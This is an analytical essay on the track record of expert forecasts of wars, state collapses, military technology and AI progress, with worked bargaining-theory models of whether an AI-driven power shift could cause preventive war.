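Most Western specialists on the Soviet Union knew by the 1980s that its economy was in trouble, but few expected the state to disappear. They had spent decades explaining why it was stable, and it had survived famine, purges and a German invasion. CIA analysts did warn of a possible coup by hardliners, but only in April 1991, four months before one took place and eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

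Some people foresaw the Soviet Union's collapse much earlier. The dissident Andrei Amalrik asked in a 1970 essay whether the country would survive until 1984. He expected a war with China to destroy it, so he was wrong about the cause, and his date was seven years early. Emmanuel Todd, a young French demographer, predicted the country's decline in 1976, partly because infant mortality had begun to rise and the authorities had then stopped publishing the figures. Many people who knew more about Soviet politics had ignored this evidence.

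We can't judge such forecasters without scoring their other predictions too. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, predicted in 1980 that the Soviet empire would fall within ten years. He later predicted that the American empire would fall by 2020. Scoring only the first forecast would make him look more accurate than he was.

Specialists on the Middle East missed the Arab uprisings for a similar reason. Gregory Gause, a leading scholar in the field, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2011 that he and his colleagues had not seen them coming because they had concentrated on explaining why Arab dictatorships lasted so long. They had assumed that state control of the economy would keep people loyal and that armies would stand by their rulers, but the armies in Tunisia and Egypt let the presidents fall.

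The theory of stable dictatorships was wrong about the most important cases, but it was not useless. By early 2012, uprisings had removed the rulers of four of the Arab League's 22 members: Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. A specialist who had predicted survival for all 22 would have been right about 18. The Canadian unit that did so well in Mandel and Barnes's study covered this region until the end of 2011. Mandel and Barnes sorted the unit's forecasts by difficulty and importance, but not by whether they concerned a sudden break, so the unit could have missed the uprisings altogether and still had a high average.

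### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Around the turn of 2022, a research project at the College of William & Mary polled American scholars of international relations, and more than half expected Russia to use additional military force against Ukraine within a year. That is a respectable result, but the question covered anything from a limited attack in the Donbas to an assault on Kyiv, so scholars who answered yes may not have expected the war that came. Public forecasting sites also asked about an invasion, but with different wording and deadlines, so the results don't allow a fair comparison between amateurs and the scholars.

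The clearest warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine came from the American and British governments, which had intercepted Russian plans and began describing them publicly in late 2021. French intelligence disagreed. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his country's analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would bring monstrous losses and that Russia had other options. They were right about the losses, but Russia invaded anyway. Bloch had made a similar mistake when he foresaw trench warfare but thought it would keep states from going to war. The Americans predicted the invasion but expected Kyiv to fall quickly.

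An earlier false alarm made the warnings harder to believe. In 2002 American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium for a bomb, but the tubes were for ordinary rockets. Some European officials still had that mistake in mind 20 years later.

### Why new wars are hard for statistical models

Researchers also build statistical models to forecast armed conflict, and these are good at predicting that existing wars will continue. In a hypothetical world of 160 countries, 20 are at war. Over the next year, two of those wars end and two begin elsewhere. A forecast of no change in any country would be right for 156 countries, or 97.5%, but would miss both new wars.

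Suppose a better model flags 14 of the 140 peaceful countries and catches one of the two new wars. Thirteen of its 14 warnings are still false. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call predicting conflict in peaceful countries the hard problem of conflict prediction. They find that recent violence is the best predictor of future violence, so outbreaks are hardest to predict in countries that have had none. Changes in newspaper coverage help somewhat in those countries. Great-power wars are even harder to predict because there have been so few for a model to learn from.

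### Whether anyone else caught the breaks

Specialists' failures support the AI-focused argument only if some other group would have done better. Tetlock's specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, who were also well informed about world affairs. In the long-range study, non-specialists did worse on nuclear weapons and no better on borders. Official economists did no better than private ones at forecasting recessions. Todd beat most specialists on the Soviet Union, but he was one demographer and doesn't represent a group whose other predictions anyone has scored.

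The Good Judgment Project's best volunteers are the most promising alternative. They were very good at questions that resolve within months, and when they said 95%, they were much closer to the truth than Friedman's officials. Their results suggest that specialists could improve by using numbers, keeping score and working in teams, but don't show that the volunteers can foresee a structural break years ahead.

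These results don't rule out that AI-focused analysts have identified a real risk. They may know more about AI than security experts do, just as the nuclear specialists knew more about reactors and enrichment than their colleagues. But a war over AI would depend partly on decisions like those that change borders, and subject knowledge gave experts no advantage in forecasting border changes.

### What a warning is worth

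How much a warning should change anyone's mind depends on how often the forecaster warns when nothing happens. Let *b* be the share of periods that bring a shock, *h* the share of shocks the forecaster flags, and *f* the share of quiet periods she flags by mistake. The chance that a warning is right is

h × b / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose shocks come in 10% of periods, and compare two invented forecasters over 1,000 periods, of which 100 bring a shock.

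| | Sensitive forecaster (*h* = 80%, *f* = 30%) | Strict forecaster (*h* = 30%, *f* = 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks flagged | 80 | 30 |
| Shocks missed | 20 | 70 |
| False alarms | 270 | 27 |
| Warnings that are right | 80 of 350, or 23% | 30 of 57, or 53% |

The sensitive forecaster catches most of the shocks, but more than three-quarters of her warnings are wrong because there are nine times as many quiet periods as shocks. Slightly more than half of the strict forecaster's warnings are right, but she misses 70 shocks out of 100. Neither is a good guide to *s*, since someone who counted warnings would think that shocks come in 35% of periods if they followed the sensitive forecaster, or 6% if they followed the strict one.

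Which of them to follow depends on what a government would do with the warning. Let *C* be the cost of preparing for one period and *L* the loss that preparation avoids if a shock comes. Following the sensitive forecaster saves 80*L* and costs 350*C*, while following the strict one saves 30*L* and costs 57*C*. Preparing in every period, without listening to either, saves 100*L* and costs 1,000*C*. The best policy then changes with the ratio of *L* to *C*:

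| Loss avoided, compared with the cost of preparing | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.9 times | Don't prepare |
| 1.9 to 5.9 times | Follow the strict forecaster |
| 5.9 to 32.5 times | Follow the sensitive forecaster |
| More than 32.5 times | Always prepare |

A sensitive forecaster is therefore useful when the response is cheap and harmless, such as repairing software or testing a backup communications link. At the 50-to-one ratio in the earlier insurance example, a government should prepare all the time and needs no forecaster. A strict forecaster is better when the response is expensive or hard to repeat, such as mobilising reserves, because a few false alarms could use up the money and the public's patience.

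Even the strict forecaster's warnings are wrong too often to justify an attack. A state that bombed its rival's data centres each time she warned of a shock would be acting on a false alarm almost half the time, and each attack could start the war it was meant to prevent.

AI-focused analysts are warning of a shock, while the specialists mostly aren't. Suppose the analysts are like the sensitive forecaster, the specialists are like the strict one, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 periods, the analysts would warn alone in 318, and a shock would occur in 56 of those, or about 18%. That is nearly twice the base rate, so their warning deserves attention even though the specialists disagree. If both groups warned independently, the chance of a shock would be about 75%.

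Nobody knows the real values of *h* and *f* for warnings of a war over AI, because too few of those warnings have reached their forecast dates.

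## How well experts forecast military technology and AI

Forecasts of weapons are easier to score than warnings of war because the dates for many of them have already passed. In the 1990s, several American writers described the military technology they expected by 2020. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 predictions from five of these works and asked ten senior Army scientists to rate them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average rating was 0.76.

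### How the Army scientists scored the forecasts

The five works were a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of an Army planning project, a novel, and Michael O'Hanlon's 2000 book, whose forecasts he later graded himself. Kott and Perconti excluded purely naval and air weapons, as well as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. They counted a prediction as entirely true if a finished system in any country had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even as an experiment.

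| Type of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against visible targets | 0.50 |

The three kinds of information technology averaged 0.87, and the four physical kinds averaged 0.65. A 2002 study by R. E. Albright found a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half of those in other fields. Albright suggested that computing was already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. If that trend still holds, it should be easier to predict what AI software can do than when armies will have the robots and lasers they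 hope to control with it.

The lowest figure in the table is low partly because four of the nine predictions about weapons against visible targets form two pairs that nearly contradict each other. For example, some writers expected aircraft to carry lasers that could shoot down other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles. When two predictions contradict each other, their scores average 0.5 whatever happens.

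### Why other studies found much lower accuracy

A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead succeeded. Most of the gap between this and Kott and Perconti's 76% probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues allowed a timing error of up to 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted year. A 1995 forecast of a weapon for 2020 would succeed only if the weapon appeared between mid-2012 and mid-2027. If it appeared in 2005, Fye and colleagues would call the forecast a failure, while Kott and Perconti would call it entirely true.

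Accepting evidence from any country also made some predictions very easy. One was that a tank would fire a laser-guided munition, which Soviet tanks had been able to do since the 1980s, before the prediction was made.

Vague wording was harder to deal with. Kott and Perconti dropped statements such as "growing role of information", which nobody could have scored. They also removed caveats, so "X may be available if research on Z goes well" became "X will be available". Removing the caveats gives a cautious writer too much credit if X arrives and too much blame if it doesn't. Assessors could still disagree about the statements that were kept. One source predicted that a "combat air platform" would use tilting rotors. The US Marines had been flying tiltrotor aircraft for years, but as transports, and most assessors gave the prediction half a point.

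More seriously, Kott and Perconti counted only technologies that somebody had predicted, a limitation they acknowledge. A writer who makes four predictions and gets three right scores 75%, even if 20 important weapons arrive that she never mentioned. Their study therefore measures how often predictions came true, whereas the recession study in the previous section measured how often forecasters predicted the recessions that occurred. Experts could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

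People also remember some forecasts better because they came true. In 2014 newspapers praised the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov for predictions he had made 50 years earlier, but Kott and Perconti know of no one who has scored the whole set. They searched the literature systematically to avoid this problem, though a search can only find what libraries and readers have kept. The novel in their sample, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020* (1991), impressed them by predicting some technology accurately, but its politics were much less accurate. In the story, American troops fight for a surviving Soviet Union against enemies armed by Japan.

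### Weapons that never mattered

The nuclear-powered aircraft is an example of a weapon that experts expected but no country put into service. The US Air Force began work on one in 1946, hoping for a bomber that could stay in the air for days. In the 1950s a converted B-36 made 47 flights with a reactor on board, but the reactor never powered the engines. The crew's radiation shielding was extremely heavy. In December 1958 the magazine *Aviation Week* falsely reported that the Soviet Union was already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. President Kennedy cancelled the American programme in 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion. By then, missiles and refuelling in flight had removed most of the need for it.

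A weapon can also work in a test but have little military value. In February 2010 the Airborne Laser, a Boeing 747 with a laser in its nose, destroyed a ballistic missile in a test. The Pentagon gave it up soon afterwards, after spending about $5 billion, partly because the aircraft would have had to circle dangerously close to the enemy's launch sites. A forecaster who had predicted a flying laser that could shoot down missiles could claim to have been right, but that prediction would have been a very poor basis for planning a war.

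The Air Force spent 15 years on a technology shock that didn't happen, and neither case can be explained simply by military experts' inability to imagine change.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The same tests apply to forecasts of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on a tournament the institute held in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Several concerned *benchmarks*, standard tests that researchers use to compare AI models.

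| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

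Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the AI experts. The olympiad result alone favours the AI experts by nearly four to one. The same advances in language models drove the results on all four questions, so multiplying their ratios, which gives about 65 to one, greatly overstates the evidence.

This supports the AI-focused complaint. People who were very good at forecasting world events gave far too little weight to rapid progress in AI, and people who knew the field did better. But on the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times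 as much and the experts 60 times.

In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were closer to the truth only in AI. Knowing a technology well may make people optimistic about it whether or not the optimism is justified. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters, like Tetlock's specialists, failed to beat simple rules such as "no change".

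The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who were more accurate on the 38 short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term catastrophes than the others. Short-term accuracy therefore does little to show whose estimates of long-term risks to trust.

### The 2026 panel

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying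 these figures gives a rough chance of 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The panel also forecast results on a benchmark from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the longest tasks, measured by those times, that a model can complete with a given reliability. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. With more than seven months of the year left, the increase from 1.5 hours was 84% of what the median expert expected by year end.

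That result suggests that the typical expert was too cautious about software tasks, which is some reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late. 2050 could still be right, because a model that can do a full day's programming may fall short in law, management or teaching.

Superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, but they have since changed their minds more. They now expect a model to handle eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert does.

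### AI 2027 and its authors' grades

AI-focused analysts have erred in the opposite direction. In February 2026, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, checked the story's predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that rate, a milestone that the story places 24 months after its publication in April 2025 would take 37 months and arrive in May 2028.

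The AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts, and another grader might have made different choices that changed the result. Its lowest mark, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The mark was low mostly because the forecasters had changed their minds about how much AI was already helping, one of them explained in comments at Second Thoughts, a blog that had reviewed the story. They had made their original estimate before METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The project also averaged AI companies' revenue and market value into a single mark of 80%, even though revenue alone was ahead of the story's forecast. Still, it published numbers that anyone could check, and gave its own forecasts an unfavorable overall grade.

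The *AI 2027* team has also changed its dates. According to Lifland in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, but that median had moved later by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by another co-author, has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In late 2025 Kokotajlo said he expected AGI around 2030. The AI Futures Project published a post in January 2026 to correct misunderstandings about these changes, and that spring the team moved its dates partway back toward the earlier ones.

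A median date leaves a 50% chance that the event will come later, so moving it by three years is a smaller failure than the story's title suggests. Other enthusiasts were less careful, and *2025 in AI predictions* lists several forecasts that failed outright, including a programmer's offer to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics.

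Kokotajlo's reputation rests largely on an earlier forecast, a 2021 post describing what he expected of AI over the next five years. Much of it came true, but Astral Codex Ten lists three misses. He expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. Although he expected the chip limits and the Diplomacy win too late, his 2025 forecast expected AI in general to advance too quickly. The 2021 post is famous because it did so well, so it is a poor sample of what AI-focused analysts were predicting at the time.

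Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that forecasters generally expected too much of 2025, as he did, although its author doesn't think they should change their views much as a result. Forecasters were too cautious in 2022, too bold about 2025, and apparently too cautious again in the spring of 2026. So far, progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than the typical expert on the institute's panel expected.

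### From a benchmark score to a military effect

Nearly all these scored forecasts are about benchmarks, but the argument about war also depends on forecasts of how useful AI will be in practice and how it will change the balance between armed forces.

METR's experiment with programmers shows how much AI models' test scores can differ from their usefulness in practice. The models of early 2025 did well on programming tests, yet they slowed down experienced programmers working on software they knew by 19%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is out of date, but people still can't infer usefulness directly from a test score. According to METR (2025), significant disagreement also remains about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. To find out where experts disagree most, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey asking eight experts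 and ten superforecasters what would follow from various hypothetical advances. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect AGI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it.

Military effect is even harder to forecast because the enemy responds. Russian units began jamming Ukrainian drones and then copied them, whereas a mathematics problem doesn't change when a model learns to solve it. Kott and Perconti deliberately asked only whether a weapon had passed its tests, because its success in operations depends on whether a war breaks out and what kind of war it is.

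Suppose two analysts are certain that an AI model will reach some benchmark score in 2028. The first gives a 90% chance that armed forces will find it useful within five years of that and, if they do, an 80% chance that it will shift the military balance before rivals adapt. The second puts these chances at 60% and 40%.

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Model reaches the score | 100% | 100% |
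| Armed forces find it useful | 90% | 60% |
| It then shifts the military balance | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of a technology shock | 72% | 24% |

If the model reaches the score on time, both analysts were right, and the result doesn't show which of them has the better estimate of *s*. A good record on benchmarks does suggest that the forecaster understands the technology, and if models had stopped improving, both analysts would have to lower their estimates. But neither the superforecasters' mistake about the olympiad nor an AI researcher's correct prediction of the gold medal shows how well these forecasters would judge a weapon.

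### What security specialists expect

At least one survey, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, has asked security specialists for their AI timelines. The median respondent expected human-level AI around 2032, and the researchers knew of no earlier public data of this kind. In a broader poll by Aylward and colleagues, a majority expected it by 2036. Both groups of practitioners gave earlier dates than the AI experts on the institute's panel, the opposite of what we would expect if security experts underrated AI. Some of the difference is due to definitions, because neither survey's definition required the system to be affordable or a panel to agree that it qualified.

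Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of security specialists. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations, and 93% of the people who completed the survey had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The results therefore mostly exclude specialists who rarely think about AI, who are the people accused of underrating it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project.

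The respondents agreed much more about the technology than about its effects. When asked how AI would affect conflict, 32% were unsure, 23% expected new great-power conflict, 19% expected more frequent regional conflicts, and 15% expected no significant change. On a narrower question, 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% thought it would reduce that risk.

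Many also expected armed forces to adopt AI slowly because they have too few trained people, keep data in systems that can't share it, and take a long time to buy things. One wrote that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Someone with that view could expect AGI by 2032 and still put *s* fairly low for the next ten years.

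The survey asked each respondent for an early, a middle and a late date, so researchers will eventually be able to score the answers. They may have trouble agreeing on when to do it, because the survey defined an AGI-like system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence "in all domains". Judges could disagree about whether a system meets that definition, much as the Army's scientists argued about tilting rotors.

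## Whether new weapons make great-power war more likely

Great-power wars have been too rare for researchers to measure the gap between *w1* and *w0*, the risks of war with and without a technology shock, by counting cases. Political scientists have therefore relied heavily on theory, starting with why states fight at all when war is so destructive.

### Why bargaining fails

Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 to each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Each can expect 50 − 20 = 30 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each side more than 30. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon argued that such deals exist before most wars, so explaining a war requires explaining why the two sides didn't agree to a deal.

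Fearon gave two main reasons why states may fight rather than settle. A state may know something about its strength or resolve that its rival doesn't, and it has a reason to bluff, so the two sides can't agree on the odds. Or they may agree on the odds, but a state that is growing stronger can't bind itself not to use its future strength to demand a better deal. This is called a *commitment problem*. The declining state need not expect an attack. Fearon wrote, in a passage quoted in Bas and Coe's *Arms Diffusion and War* (2012), that it "fears the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger".

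Robert Powell developed this idea in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006). He showed that several apparently different causes of war involve the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. The rising state would like to concede enough to keep its rival from attacking, but it can only hand over what it has now, and that may not be enough.

### A worked example

Two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period. Either can start a war, and the winner keeps the whole prize forever. Both sides suffer a loss in every period after a war, whoever wins. Both states value each period at 0.9 times the one before, so the prize is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

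The declining state would win a war with probability 0.6 today but only 0.3 after a shift in power. War reduces its payoff by 0.1 per period.

War now: (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5

War after the shift: (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 2

Once the shift has happened, the rising state has no reason to offer a deal worth more than 2. Before the shift, the most it can offer is the whole prize for one period:

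Best peaceful deal: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

The declining state therefore fights. The rising state could promise to be generous later, but its rival knows that it would have no reason to keep its promise. The declining state would fight even if the rising state didn't drive a hard bargain. If war also costs the rising state 0.1 per period, it could get 6 by fighting after the shift, so it would never leave its rival more than 4. The best peaceful deal would be worth 4.6 to the declining state, still less than the 5 it gets by fighting now.

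Now suppose the shift is uncertain and has a probability *q*. If it doesn't come, the declining state keeps a position worth 5:

1 + 0.9 × (2*q* + 5(1 − *q*)) = 5.5 − 2.7*q*

This falls below 5 when *q* is more than about 19%, which can be true even if the declining state thinks the shift is unlikely.

| Situation | War now | Best peaceful deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain shift | 5 | 2.8 | War |
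| 30% chance of a shift | 5 | 4.69 | War |
| 10% chance of a shift | 5 | 5.23 | Peace |
| Certain shift, spread evenly over six periods | 5 | 5.05 | Peace |
| Certain shift, war costs 0.55 per period | 0.5 | 1 | Peace |

The fourth row illustrates Powell's point about speed. The declining state's chance of winning still falls to 0.3, but by only 0.05 per period, so the rising state can concede enough in each period to compensate for that period's loss.

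In the last row, war now is worth (0.6 − 0.55) ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 to the declining state. After the shift, war would leave that state worse off than surrendering the whole prize, so it would accept a deal that gave it nothing. The best peaceful deal therefore gives it the whole prize for one period, which is worth 1 and so is better than fighting. With a certain and sudden shift, war stops being worthwhile in this example once it costs 0.5 per period.

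Nuclear retaliation can easily raise the expected loss from war that far. Suppose an ordinary war causes a loss of 0.1 per period and nuclear retaliation would add 4. A 10% chance of retaliation then brings the expected loss to 0.5. An attacker would have to be more than 90% sure of disarming its rival for a preventive war to make sense, even if it expected to lose everything by waiting.

The example simplifies by treating each state as a single decision-maker who knows the odds, weighs average outcomes and cares only about its share of the prize. It also assumes that neither state can prevent the shift without war or make up for it by buying other weapons. Bas and Coe make similar assumptions and defend them for the most important weapons. A Maori tribe without muskets couldn't restore the balance by making more clubs, and an arms-control agreement can't work if neither side can check that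 the other is obeying it. Bas and Coe also leave out limited attacks, such as a raid on a single reactor, arguing that states would launch these for the same reasons as a war if they were more efficient, but might have to repeat them.

### Uncertain and temporary shifts

In the earlier models, everyone could see a shift coming. Bas and Coe let it arrive by chance. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. They apply this to the Musket Wars of early 19th-century New Zealand, when a European ship carrying guns might land near one tribe and not another. Tribes with new muskets tried to destroy or enslave tribes without them, and Bas and Coe argue that they did so partly to keep their rivals from getting muskets too.

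States act on what they expect, so a bad forecast can prevent a war as well as cause one. Bas and Coe suggest that the United States held back from attacking the Soviet Union partly because it expected to keep its nuclear monopoly for much longer than it did. In the example, a government would keep the peace if it put the chance of a shift at 10% but fight if it put the chance at 30%. The CIA's poor estimate of the date of the first Soviet test may therefore have made the late 1940s safer, although the small American stockpile was another good reason not to attack.

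A temporary lead can cause a war too. Suppose the rising state will have its 0.7 chance of winning for only one period, after which the old balance returns. It gets 6 by fighting in that period, but peace gives it at most the whole prize for one period and then half of it, or 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. It will therefore attack while it can, and its rival, expecting this, has a reason to attack first. Bas and Coe reach the same conclusion more generally, finding that preventive war becomes more likely when states expect a war later anyway. If both sides face costs of 0.55 per period, neither attacks.

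A temporary lead in AI isn't necessarily reassuring, but the threat of nuclear retaliation could make even a permanent lead tolerable. Both conclusions depend on how fast power would shift and how much a state would lose by attacking.

### Easy conquest

Other research examines the *offence–defence balance*, which is how easy it is to take territory compared with holding it. Stephen Van Evera, who blamed the First World War partly on the cult of the offensive, argued in *Causes of War* (1999) that when conquest is easy, aggressors have more to gain and even peaceful states feel insecure, so they try to seize better borders and strike before their rivals do. He added that shifts in power also matter more then, because a state that falls slightly behind can lose everything. He tested his argument on European history since 1789, ancient China and the United States, and concluded that war was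 far more likely when conquest was easy or leaders thought it was.

The second condition mattered to him because he thought leaders imagined easy conquest much more often than it existed. It also helps his theory account for 1914, when the great powers went to war even though machine guns and barbed wire made attacking very hard. His measure of the balance includes weapons, geography, alliances and popular support for governments. This makes the measure more realistic, but makes it harder to tell how much of any result is due to technology.

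Keir Lieber tested the effect of technology more directly in *War and the Engineers* (2005). He studied four innovations that should have affected decisions about war if any did: railways, the rifles and artillery of the late 19th century, tanks, and nuclear weapons. He found little sign that they had. Scholars usually count railways as defensive, since a retreating army can tear up the track behind it, but Prussia used them in its quick victories over Austria and France. Hitler set out to conquer Europe before his generals knew how decisive their tanks would be, and Germany adopted the plan that broke through the French lines in 1940 five months into the war.

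Lieber also disputes the usual account of 1914, that false optimism about attack caused the war. He argues that many German commanders expected a long and terrible war but wanted it anyway because they hoped to dominate Europe. The younger Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the General Staff in 1914, had told the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting. But Germany's actual war plan depended on defeating France quickly, so a general who feared a long war could still have gambled on winning quickly. Lieber's evidence weakens the usual account without ruling it out.

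Another problem, which Stephen Biddle raises and his study of the Gulf War illustrated, is that the same weapons favour attackers or defenders depending on how armies use them. In July 1916 the British lost more than 57,000 men on the first day of the Somme and gained very little ground. In March 1918 the Germans attacked in the same region with few tanks and advanced up to 40 miles in two weeks. The main change was in how their artillery and infantry worked together. In July 1944 a British force with far more tanks than the Germans attacked a deep German defence near Caen, lost hundreds of tanks and failed to break out.

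If Biddle is right, no weapon inherently favors attack or defense. A government deciding whether to fight would have to compare its army's skill with its enemy's, and governments often get that wrong. Drones currently make it very hard to advance in Ukraine, but they might not have the same effect in a war between two other armies.

Even a reliable measure of the offense-defense balance wouldn't make the harm from war easy to forecast. Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that states can suffer most when attackers have a moderate advantage. A large advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and quicker. When the advantage is moderate, states must spend heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that do occur are longer and more destructive. A technology that made war less frequent could therefore still leave everyone worse off.

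### Whether nuclear weapons reduced war

Statistical studies of nuclear weapons usually compare pairs of states. In 2009 Robert Rauchhaus found that, compared with two states without nuclear weapons, two states with them were much less likely to fight a war with each other, while pairs in which only one state had them were more likely to. This fits the bargaining model well, since nuclear weapons make war more destructive for both sides only when both can retaliate with them.

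In 2015, Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that the earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight, which nobody should believe. A statistical model can produce such a figure when one group contains no wars, because any reduction, however large, then fits the data. India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and by the usual count more than a thousand soldiers died. When Bell and Miller reanalysed the question with more suitable methods, they found no significant difference in the risk of war. They did find more low-level conflict when one side had nuclear weapons, apparently because nuclear states take an interest in more parts of the world.

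A study that finds "no significant difference" could easily have missed a large reduction in war caused by nuclear weapons, because there have never been more than a few dozen pairs of nuclear-armed states and wars between any two states are rare. States also tend to seek nuclear weapons because they already face serious threats. India and Pakistan were dangerous rivals before they had the bomb, so comparing them with Norway and Peru tells us little about what the bomb changed.

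The period before a state gets the bomb is more relevant to AI. David Sobek, Dennis Foster and Samuel Robison found in 2012 that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the greater the risk that another state would attack it. The risk dropped sharply once it had them. That is what the commitment problem predicts, and it gives some support to the idea that a technology can be most dangerous just before it arrives. But the study covered all militarised conflicts, most of which never become wars, and few of the countries attacked could have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

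### Whether peace since 1945 could be chance

In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether the long absence of very large wars since 1945 was more than luck. His data covered 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Of the 24 deadliest, 19 began before 1940 and five afterwards. If such wars had started at the same average rate throughout, we would expect eight or nine after 1940, with about a 10% chance of five or fewer. That is suggestive, but researchers usually want a chance of 5% or less before calling a change significant. Using his own more detailed model, Clauset estimated that the pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could statistically distinguish it from chance.

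The late political scientist Bear Braumoeller was equally doubtful in *Only the Dead* (2019). He measured how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so, and found no steady decline over two centuries. The rate rose during the Cold War and fell when it ended. He also found no sign that wars have become less likely to grow into enormous ones. He thought each period's rules and alliances explained much of the variation.

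Other statisticians disagree. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård (2020) used a model that allowed the pattern of war deaths to change at an unknown date, and found evidence of a shift towards less deadly wars around 1965. Results depend on how researchers define a large war and whether they adjust deaths for population. None of these studies isolates the effect of nuclear weapons, because the same decades also brought American alliances, more democracies and much more trade.

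Clauset's result gives security specialists a reason not to treat 80 years of peace between most great powers as proof that the danger has gone. It doesn't help AI-focused analysts much, though, because a record too short to show that even nuclear weapons changed the frequency of great-power war is also too short to show that technology shocks make such wars more frequent.

### Why nuclear rivals kept competing

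The superpowers built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, hunted each other's submarines and competed for allies all over the world, which should have been unnecessary if secure arsenals made conquest impossible. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that this competition was a reasonable response to real worries. Leaders couldn't be sure how much retaliation was enough to deter an enemy. They also feared that a secure arsenal would not stay secure, and a state with a weaker army needed extra nuclear options to deter a conventional attack.

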